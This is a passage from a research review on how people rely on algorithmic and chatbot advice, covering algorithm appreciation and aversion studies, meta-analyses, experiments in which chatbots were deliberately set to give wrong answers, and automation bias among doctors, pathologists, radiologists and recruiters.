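That conclusion rests on three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was poor. The tournament estimate for the chance of sanctions was 12 percent. The sanctions came on December 29, two days before the deadline, so the advice scored 0.88² + 0.88² = 1.55, about three times as bad as the 0.5 for answering 50 percent. On that question, a professional who began with a higher probability was better off ignoring the advice. The two groups also differed in much more than expertise. The professionals were older on average, for example, and only three of the 70 were women. The evidence that the professionals took less advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that this made them worse forecasters.

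### How much reliance would have been right

In most of these experiments, participants knew too little about the algorithm for anyone to say how much weight they should have given its advice. The exception is the study in which participants learned that the algorithm had drawn on 314 people's estimates. Among its 671 participants, the average weight on advice (WOA) was 0.34 for the algorithm and 0.24 for one randomly chosen person.

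The researchers set the ideal weights at 1 and 0.5, so participants fell short by 0.66 and 0.26. The paper reports these shortfalls in a passage about how much weight people gave the advice, so a reader can easily mistake them for the weights. That mistake would reverse the finding for the algorithm, because a weight of 0.66 would suggest that people came fairly close to using it properly.

Here the two sources did differ in quality, so some difference in weight was justified. The ideal weights were 0.5 apart and participants' weights were 0.10 apart, so participants favored the algorithm only a fifth as much as they should have.

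### Why these experiments could not show harm

The advice about the man's weight was almost perfect, so anything that moved people closer to it looked beneficial. At the average rates of adjustment in the first experiment, someone whose first guess was 20 pounds from the advice would end up 11 pounds from it if she thought it came from an algorithm and 14 if she thought it came from people.

Now suppose that her first guess was exactly right and the advice was 20 pounds too high, a case the experiment did not include. If she behaved the same way, she would finish nine pounds off with the algorithm label and six with the human one. The extra trust that reduced her error by three pounds before would now increase it by the same amount.

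The tasks also made compromise easy. A participant who half trusted the algorithm could move their estimate halfway toward its advice, which limited the error if the advice was wrong. And because the advice was only a number, participants had no reasoning that could persuade them or reveal a flaw.

Finally, participants made their judgments without learning how accurate the algorithm had been. The researchers defended this choice by pointing out that many real forecasts go years without a result. But people who use an algorithm every day often see some of its mistakes.

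### What changes when people see the algorithm err

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies on how people respond to those mistakes. In the first, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers. They used information such as test scores and work experience to predict the percentile rank of real past applicants among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted these ranks from the same data.

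The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result after each. The second made its own 15 predictions, with the same feedback. The third saw both sets of results, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants. They earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

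People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even though it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. The same thing happened when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

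Participants' confidence followed the same pattern. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among those who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had watched it. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, lowered participants' confidence in themselves by less than half as much, and that drop was not statistically significant.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In a version of the airline task with more than a thousand participants, those who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. After seeing its results, people expected about 15, which was still far too many but much closer. Their forecasts for themselves also fell by about half, from 17 states to between eight and nine, but they actually got two right.

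People who had seen the model's results still believed that it was better than they were, but fewer of them chose it. Among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction, 63 percent bet on it if they had not seen it perform, and 55 percent did if they had. Dietvorst and his co-authors also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human. Many people seem to have wanted the model to be clearly better before they would give up control.

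These results conflict with algorithm appreciation less than the two names suggest. Participants in the label experiments, like the group that skipped the feedback stage, had not seen the algorithm perform. People may start with high expectations of an algorithm and lower them when they see it fail. The tasks also differed, since participants in a label experiment could take as much of the advice as they liked, while an admissions officer had to commit to one source for all ten applicants.

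People don't always punish an algorithm more than a human expert for a visible error. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, asked participants to forecast river levels over ten rounds and stack sandbags to match. Everyone received the same forecasts as advice, which some believed came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. The first was so bad that anyone who followed it lost 30 percent of their tokens, and the other nine were good. The researchers expected people to punish the algorithm more heavily, but found no such reaction. Over the following rounds, use of the advice increased more among those who believed it came from an algorithm.

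With only 87 participants in the final analysis, this experiment could easily have missed a modest aversion. Its participants also saw a very different pattern of errors. The admissions model was off by more than 20 percentiles on average, so participants repeatedly saw it miss. The river forecaster made one large mistake and then did well, and participants could see its average error over the previous 34 periods, which would have helped them recognize the mistake as unusual.

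Dietvorst and colleagues drew the hopeful conclusion that people will be more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see it err. That is good news if the algorithm is better than the alternative and nobody could have caught its mistakes, but less so for someone like the office manager, who trusted the AI because she never heard about most of its errors.

### Harder tasks

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports that the label has a larger effect when people find a task difficult. Across three experiments, 1,500 people estimated the size of crowds in photographs. They then saw advice that was attributed to either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number.

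In the first experiment, participants gave the advice about 0.11 more weight on easy pictures if it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and the gap was 0.04 wider on hard ones. In the second, each participant saw five pictures with each label. The label made no reliable difference on easy pictures, so the preference for the algorithm came entirely from the hard ones. The third experiment, which included some advice that was twice the true number, again found a wider gap on hard pictures, although people discounted bad advice slightly more when they thought it came from an algorithm.

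Participants took more advice on hard pictures whoever the adviser was, and they had good reason to, since their own guesses were worse. In the first experiment, that increase was about 0.13, much larger than the extra 0.04 for the algorithm. The label effect may reflect a belief that dense pictures confuse a crowd as much as they confuse anyone, while a computer just counts. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments had found no effect of difficulty, or the opposite one, so the result may depend on the task. If it holds more widely, people rely on algorithms most where they are least able to judge the answer themselves.

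In the first experiment, the two groups were equally confident and equally quick on the first picture, before anyone had received advice. Over the whole experiment, those who received algorithmic advice were more confident in the guesses they made before seeing it and spent slightly less time on each picture. The shorter times are consistent with people trying less hard when they expect a good answer, though the difference was barely distinguishable from chance.

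### Why the pooled averages disagree

Researchers usually combine experiments that use different measures by converting the results to a common scale, Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. In the first photograph experiment, the averages differed by 0.15 and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so d was about 0.42. In research on AI, a positive d usually means that people responded better to AI than to a human, and a negative d means the reverse.

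In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), Xin Qin and seven co-authors combined 442 such effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI for a task only if they think it is more capable than humans at that task and see no need for personal treatment. Coders rated the tasks on both conditions. The average d was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere.

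If responses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen response to AI is more favorable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 58 percent of the time. With a d of −0.50, that falls to 36 percent. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives forecasting product sales as a task where people favor AI. People are reluctant to let AI diagnose skin cancer, even though it has proved at least as good as people at this, because they want a diagnosis that considers them as individuals.

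The finding about capability is close to common sense, since people are unlikely to prefer an adviser they think is worse. The finding about personal treatment adds more, because it means that better performance alone may not make people prefer an adviser. The experiment on romantic attraction may not be a counterexample, even though the subject is very personal. Participants were predicting a stranger's taste and had nothing at stake except a possible prize, so perhaps they saw no need for advice tailored to a particular person.

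Two such ratings can't predict what a single experiment will find. With eight outliers removed, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that 80 percent of new results would fall between −0.14 and 0.67, even for tasks where AI seemed more capable and personal treatment unnecessary. A new experiment on one of these tasks could therefore still find mild aversion. Coders also rated the tasks afterward, and the participants may have seen them differently.

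Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21, a slight aversion equivalent to a more favorable response to AI 44 percent of the time. An overall average depends on which tasks researchers happened to study, so this result can be consistent with the positive d of 0.27 for tasks that favor AI. Suppose that the two averages from the *Psychological Bulletin*, 0.27 for those tasks and −0.50 for the rest, applied everywhere. If 38 percent of effects came from tasks that favor AI, the overall average would be 0.38 × 0.27 − 0.62 × 0.50, or about −0.21. If 80 percent did, it would be about +0.12, even with the same attitudes to each task.

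The kind of AI also matters, but the two analyses are hard to reconcile on this. Zehnle and her co-authors found the most negative responses to robots and other AI with a body, while Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. Both could be right if robots do well at some tasks and badly at others, but the disagreement is a reason not to read much into either result. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal* reports that responses also varied by field, from most negative in areas such as transportation, law and social welfare to least negative in business operations and management.

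Results also differ because studies measure "preferring AI" in different ways, such as moving an estimate toward a suggested number, saying that a system seems fair, or agreeing to ride in a driverless car. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI across 287 effects, but only 134 of them resemble the label experiments. In the other 153, the AI carried out a task itself instead of giving advice. Another meta-analysis, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred it from humans, while people who merely evaluated advice had no significant preference.

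That result may differ from the label experiments, whose participants also had to decide, because the preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Guessing a stranger's weight is such a decision. The way appreciation is measured also matters. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger in what people said about AI than in what they did, so a survey may make people look keener on AI than their decisions would.

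The averages also depend on when researchers ran the studies. Zehnle and colleagues found that responses became less negative over their two decades of data and that the aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years, especially in judgments of AI's competence. The *Psychological Bulletin* analysis appeared in 2025, but it covers no articles dated after 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Most of its participants were responding to something quite different from the chatbots people now consult every day.

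Much of the evidence also comes from people imagining what they would do. Of the 287 effects that Li and colleagues analyzed, 280 came from hypothetical scenarios and only seven from real-world settings. Zehnle and her co-authors found that effects shrank as studies became more realistic, and they suspect that resistance to AI often results from how researchers study it. Someone reading a paragraph about an unfamiliar medical AI has little basis for judging it except a general feeling about machines, while a patient using one can also see its answer and may be in a hurry.

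## Experiments that give the public wrong answers from a chatbot

In the label experiments, the advice was usually a single number and usually good. A chatbot also explains its answer, and the explanation can make a wrong answer sound right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

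Each person saw seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed so that a wrong answer comes to mind first. A puzzle of this kind might ask what a pen costs if a notebook and the pen cost $2.20 together and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people first think of 20 cents, but then the notebook would cost $2.20 and the pair $2.40. The correct answer is 10 cents, which makes the notebook $2.10. Anyone willing to add up the prices can check an answer in a few seconds.

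The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and appeared on the same page as the puzzle. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it. If they asked about the puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. It was wrong about half the time.

### What happened when the chatbot was wrong

The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those who had one solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. These figures cover every puzzle, although participants with a chatbot opened the chat on only slightly more than half. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

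People followed the chatbot's wrong answers four times out of five, but this overstates how often it misled them. The planted error was also the mistake people were most likely to make on their own, so many of them would have been wrong anyway. The accuracy figures give a better estimate of the damage. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, and people opened the chat on 52.8 percent of them. If the chatbot made a difference only when people opened it, it caused 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27, extra mistakes per 100 consultations. By the same arithmetic, its right answers produced about 46 extra correct answers per 100.

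Participants also rated their overall confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 without the chatbot and 77.0 with it. Some of the increase was justified, because access to the chatbot had raised average accuracy to about 51 percent. If a rating of 77 means that someone expects to get 77 percent right, people were overconfident by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 with it. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident, which suggests that they mostly didn't notice the errors.

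### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, all 485 participants had the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was randomly placed, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy on the unaided puzzle from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Average accuracy with the chatbot was 51.9 percent for participants without the limit and 38.9 percent for those with it. The chatbot was wrong half the time but still seems to have helped slightly in both groups.

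Those averages combine people who used the chatbot very differently. The 170 who opened it at most once did about as well as people without it. The other 315 did very well or very badly, depending on whether its answers were right. Under the time limit, they solved 71.3 percent of puzzles when it was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. Without the limit, they solved 80.0 and 20.4 percent. People chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, the frequent users trusted AI more, but they did as well as the others on a short intelligence test.

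The third experiment tested whether bonuses and feedback would make people more careful. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. The rest got neither bonuses nor feedback. Together, the bonuses and feedback raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people overrode from 20.0 to 42.3 percent, and the share of its right answers that they followed from 87.6 to 92.2 percent. This moved people toward calibrated reliance rather than general suspicion, although they still followed most of the wrong answers.

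The rise in overrides is less impressive given that the group with pay and feedback was also better at the puzzles without the chatbot. They solved 64.2 percent of the unaided puzzles, compared with 42.4 percent for the others. When the chatbot was wrong, the two groups solved 45.5 and 30.7 percent. Wrong answers lowered the motivated group's score by 18.7 percentage points and the others' by only 11.7, but the motivated group had more right answers to lose. Each person solved only one puzzle unaided, so the difference between those losses could be due to chance, but there is no sign that pay and feedback made wrong answers less harmful. The experiment also can't separate the effects of pay and feedback, because everyone received both or neither.

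### How accurate the AI has to be

Shaw and Nave set the chatbot's error rate themselves, but their results can be used to estimate what would happen at other rates. If the AI is right on a share p of the puzzles, the average accuracy of people with access to it is

p × 71.0 + (1 − p) × 31.5

In the first experiment, people scored 45.8 percent unaided, 71.0 percent when the AI was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. On these figures, access to the AI helps on average if the AI is right more than about 36 percent of the time, since (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 0.36.

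People could benefit from an AI that is worse at the puzzles than they are because they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, and perhaps because they tended to ask about puzzles they found hard. If they copied every answer, they would break even only when the AI matched their own accuracy of 45.8 percent.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even AI accuracy | Average with a 95% accurate AI |
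|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% | 69% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% | 67% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% | 79% |

The break-even point is highest in the last row, where people needed the least help. All three figures are approximate, especially for the third experiment, which included only one unaided puzzle. Every mistake also counts as equally serious in these figures, unlike in the rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile.

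If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, people in the first experiment would average about 69 percent, which is 23 points better than with no AI but 26 points worse than if they had copied all its answers. Out of 100 puzzles, the AI would be wrong on five, and its influence on those five would reduce people's correct answers by 0.7 on average. They would still get about 28 of the other 95 wrong, mostly because they hadn't opened the chat. At this accuracy, people would therefore lose far more correct answers through under-use than through over-reliance.

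Leaving the chat closed isn't necessarily a mistake. People may enjoy puzzles, or feel that an experiment on reasoning is meant to test their own. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found similar results when the task was to search for information with a chatbot's help. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

### Would people behave the same way with a better AI?

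The calculation assumes that people would consult and follow a 95 percent accurate AI just as they did one that was wrong half the time, but they might consult it more. If they asked about every puzzle and followed right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, their average score would be about 89 percent instead of 69. But when the AI was wrong, they would be right at most about 20 percent of the time, instead of 31.5.

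Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people adjust to an assistant's record. Students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the third experiment, the assistant argued for the correct answer on either all or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of.

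Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In that group, the assistant talked 67 percent of students out of their correct answer if it had always been right before, and 21 percent if it had been wrong four times in a row. Among students who received no feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, so the assistant's earlier errors apparently did not make it less persuasive to them.

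It is therefore reasonable to assume that people's behavior stays the same when they get no feedback, at least over a few questions, but not when they do. Five conversations can't show what happens over months of use. In an earlier experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues found that students relied heavily on the assistant from the start and kept doing so as the conversations went on. The office manager was in a similar position because she never learned about most of her AI's errors.

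### Does "cognitive surrender" add anything to automation bias?

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as when using a calculator. Psychologists often divide thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave propose treating AI as a System 3 that can support the other two or replace them.

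They argue that automation bias refers to particular errors, while surrender is a broader disposition to let the AI do the thinking. That would be a real difference, but their experiments did not measure it. They took the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer, and classified them by the person's final answer. Following the chatbot's answer counted as surrender (73.2 percent of cases), and rejecting it and answering correctly counted as offloading (19.7 percent). In the remaining 7.1 percent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but were still wrong.

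"Surrender" in these experiments means the same thing as a commission error. In the notebook puzzle, someone who thought hard for a minute and mistakenly settled on 20 cents would count as having surrendered. Someone who ignored the chatbot and worked out the answer of 10 cents herself would count as having offloaded her thinking, even though she had done all of it. Someone who accepted a correct answer without thinking would not count at all.

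Shaw and Nave didn't ask participants for a first answer, so they can't count how often the chatbot led someone to abandon a correct one. A review cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in pathology, proposed measuring automation bias by that count. The estimate of 27 extra mistakes per 100 consultations is probably closer to that count than the 80 percent who followed wrong answers.

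The increase in confidence is more likely to be something new. In an interview with a business news service, The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave named two signs of surrender: doing worse than one would have without the AI, and being more confident. The usual definition of automation bias doesn't mention confidence, and people who feel surer have less reason to check. But in the third experiment, where participants rated their confidence in each answer, they were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Higher confidence alone is therefore not enough to tell thoughtless acceptance from reasonable trust.

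Nave also said in the interview that it makes sense to surrender to an AI when it is right. The term "cognitive surrender" could therefore describe a way of reaching answers that sometimes works well, whereas automation bias is a failure. Testing that idea would require evidence of how people reached their answers, such as whether they can explain them afterward. Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary written with an AI's assistance, objects that the theory makes no predictions that differ from those of automation bias. For now, cognitive surrender seems best understood as a proposed explanation for commission errors with chatbots, not a separate finding.

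### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether access to AI makes people less willing to admit that they can't answer a question. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle that a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that their chatbot, which ran on the model Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

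In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions when they had no AI and 6 percent when they could consult a chatbot. The chatbot had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time people declined to answer 44 percent of the questions without AI and 3 percent with it.

The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. Some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

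| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

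With AI, people answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling in blanks. People were also much more confident with AI in the third experiment, the only one to measure confidence. Their average rating was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, or 37.7 and 73.5 when money was at stake.

In the fourth experiment, people without AI were right on 27 percent of questions and wrong on 32 percent, so under the payment rule they would lose about 3 cents on average over six questions. People with AI were right on 16 percent and wrong on 76 percent, so they would lose about 36 cents and would have done better to decline every question.

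People were more careful with the AI when money was at stake. In the fourth experiment, they consulted it on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and they were right more often. The researchers had predicted that money would make people more willing to admit ignorance, but less so when AI was available. Instead, the increases were similar with and without AI. Even so, people with AI and money at stake declined to answer far fewer questions than people who had neither. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from checking answers elsewhere and some from guessing.

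The researchers argue that this can't have been sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. Under the payment rule, it made sense to answer whenever the chance of being right was above one half, and someone whose chatbot usually answers such questions correctly could reasonably have expected this one to do the same. When the researchers put the same six questions to three leading models, all three got the question about the character's vehicle wrong but were often right on the others.

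The marking may also have widened the gap in accuracy. The character drives a Toyota, but the scorers accepted "a car" as correct. One of the chatbot's answers was a Fiat 500, so a participant who copied it presumably received no credit, while one who guessed "a car" would have.

### What planted errors cannot show

Shaw and Nave chose their error rates, and Marcoccia and her co-authors deliberately looked for questions that their model couldn't answer, so these experiments don't show how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use. The break-even formula can convert the results to a different error rate, but somebody has to measure that rate for the questions people actually ask.

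The kind of error also matters. Shaw and Nave chose at random which puzzles the chatbot got wrong, and its wrong answer was always the most tempting one. Real errors may be harder to notice if they cluster in obscure or unusual questions, or easier if they contradict something the user knows well. An experiment in which researchers choose the errors can't show which is more common.

The rate at which people follow wrong answers can be far below the 80 percent seen with the chatbot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the public and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified objects with AI advice. On easy tasks, the researchers estimate that the public followed wrong advice about 18 percent of the time and the cadets about 8 percent. The cadets may have differed from the public in many ways besides training, but both rates were probably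 low because people could see for themselves that the advice was wrong.

Participants in the chatbot experiments also stood to gain only small sums, on questions that someone else had chosen. The tenant has a month's rent at stake and a lease she can consult, so she may well check more carefully than someone who stands to gain 20 cents. But she might check less after months of good answers from the same chatbot.

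## Experiments that give professionals wrong recommendations

In experiments, many professionals have followed wrong advice, even though they ought to be harder to mislead than people answering film trivia. A doctor, for example, often knows enough to reject a wrong diagnosis and is accountable for what happens to the patient. Many professionals have also rejected advice that would have corrected them, sometimes in the same experiment.

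### Physicians trained to question a chatbot

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. The doctors could use their ordinary reference sources and, if they wanted, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

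Half the doctors received recommendations without planted errors. For the other 22, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The errors were subtle, but a trained doctor could identify them. According to the trial's registration, also titled *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for the final diagnosis, plausible alternatives, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

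*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. On the single most likely diagnosis, the averages were 90.5 and 76.1 percent, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

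Doctors in both groups could consult the chatbot, but the comparison group received advice without planted errors. The trial therefore measured the effect of wrong AI advice, not the effect of using AI. Because no group worked without the chatbot, the 73.3 percent could be higher or lower than these doctors would have scored unaided.

It also used a very high error rate. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the average loss of 14 points means doctors lost about 28 points on each of those cases. With an AI that made similar errors in 5 percent of cases, doctors would then lose about 1.4 points on average compared with using a perfect one. The true figure could be larger, because doctors who rarely see errors may check less carefully.

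About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so there is no sign that doctors given flawed advice noticed and stopped using it. Because every participant had taken the 20-hour course, the trial can't show whether the training helped. It does show that the training did not make doctors immune to flawed advice.

### Small shifts and overturned judgments

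The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* included an unaided baseline and used errors that an AI had actually made. Twenty-eight experts, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumor cells. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

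The AI improved the estimates overall. When the experts had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. To count cases of automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25 percent, the minimum share of tumor cells for one kind of DNA sequencing. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of that threshold as the true value.

In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert changed their answer to the same side of the cutoff as the AI's. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The researchers report those 38 cases, 7 percent of the assessments with AI, as automation bias.

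So more of these switches did harm than good, even though the estimates became more accurate on average. Suppose that tumor cells make up 60 percent of one sample and 27 percent of another. An expert who raises her estimate for the first sample from 40 to 55 percent reduces her error by 15 points, but both estimates are on the right side of the cutoff, so the decision stays the same. If she then lowers her estimate for the second from 28 to 24 percent, her error on that sample grows by only two points. Her average error has still fallen, but the laboratory may now wrongly reject the second sample.

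The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared with Shaw and Nave's result that people accepted 80 percent of their chatbot's wrong answers. Some of the 38 reversals might also have happened without the AI. Experts don't always give the same figure when they see an image again two weeks later, and no group repeated the task unaided.

The researchers separated automation bias from anchoring, which is a number's pull on a later judgment. Anchoring can occur whether the AI is right or wrong, and it can occur without changing the expert's decision. To measure it, they predicted each expert's final estimate from the expert's unaided estimate and the AI's figure. The final estimate was on average 4.4 points higher when the AI's figure was 10 points higher, and 5.5 points higher when the expert's own first estimate was 10 points higher.

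The experts therefore gave the AI's estimates almost as much weight as their own. If the two were about equally accurate, the formula for combining estimates recommends roughly equal weights, so the experts' shift toward the AI is poor evidence of bias on its own. More worryingly, the experts still moved toward the AI's estimates when their own had been closer to the truth. They moved less in those cases, so they seem to have only partly recognized bad advice.

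Half the images came with a 10-second countdown. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The shift may have been reasonable, since the countdown also made unaided estimates less accurate.

Time pressure did not make experts overturn correct judgments more often. They did so in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers concluded that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition, and wide variation among them, the difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown is also an imperfect substitute for the pressure in a real laboratory, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

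### Does experience protect?

An influential 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggested that experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

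| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so those cases alone would not have shown the value of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, even the experienced readers gave the correct rating less than half the time. Like the physician trial, this experiment compared good advice with bad advice, so the gaps in the table combine the help that radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

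*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a later experiment that added readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans. Some scans showed a harmless feature that the AI had marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23 percent with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60 to 47 percent. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable with or without the AI, although 30 readings per condition are too few to rule out a modest effect.

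An experienced radiologist can judge an image on her own better than a beginner can. This should help her reject a false alarm, but it may also make her reject advice in general. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts with more years in the field gave the AI's figure less weight. That result combines good and bad figures, so it doesn't show whether they discounted mainly the bad ones or also discounted good ones that would have helped them.

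Experienced clinicians seem to gain less from AI, though *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), Vanderbilt University's summary of a review of 45 studies, describes the results as inconsistent. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI support raised the share of correct stroke-treatment decisions from 60 to 85 percent among doctors outside the specialty, and from 67 to 83 percent among junior specialists. Expert specialists' gains were not statistically significant, probably because they had less room to improve.

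Expertise also helps less when the case is hard for everyone. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that physicians working without AI chose the best treatment in only 47 percent of decisions about complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors in such cases have little to check an AI's advice against. Bainbridge's objection, that people can't supervise a machine whose judgment is better than theirs, applies to these doctors almost as well as it did to plant operators.

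Professionals who judge a case correctly may still follow wrong AI advice when they decide what to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists rated breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes with a wrong risk estimate from an AI. In 19.4 percent of the cases where they rated the image correctly despite the wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to match it. A researcher who recorded only the ratings would have missed these errors. The opposite combination, a wrong rating with the right management, occurred in 4.3 percent of evaluations. The experiment can't show why, but the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, who fears blame for contradicting the algorithm, would behave similarly.

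### When a better AI makes people less careful

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) tested whether professionals pay less attention when their AI is better. He hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés each, gave some of them algorithmic recommendations, and randomly varied how good those recommendations were. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, were more likely to choose the candidate it recommended, and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. The result came mainly from experienced recruiters, which counts against the idea that experience protects people from this effect.

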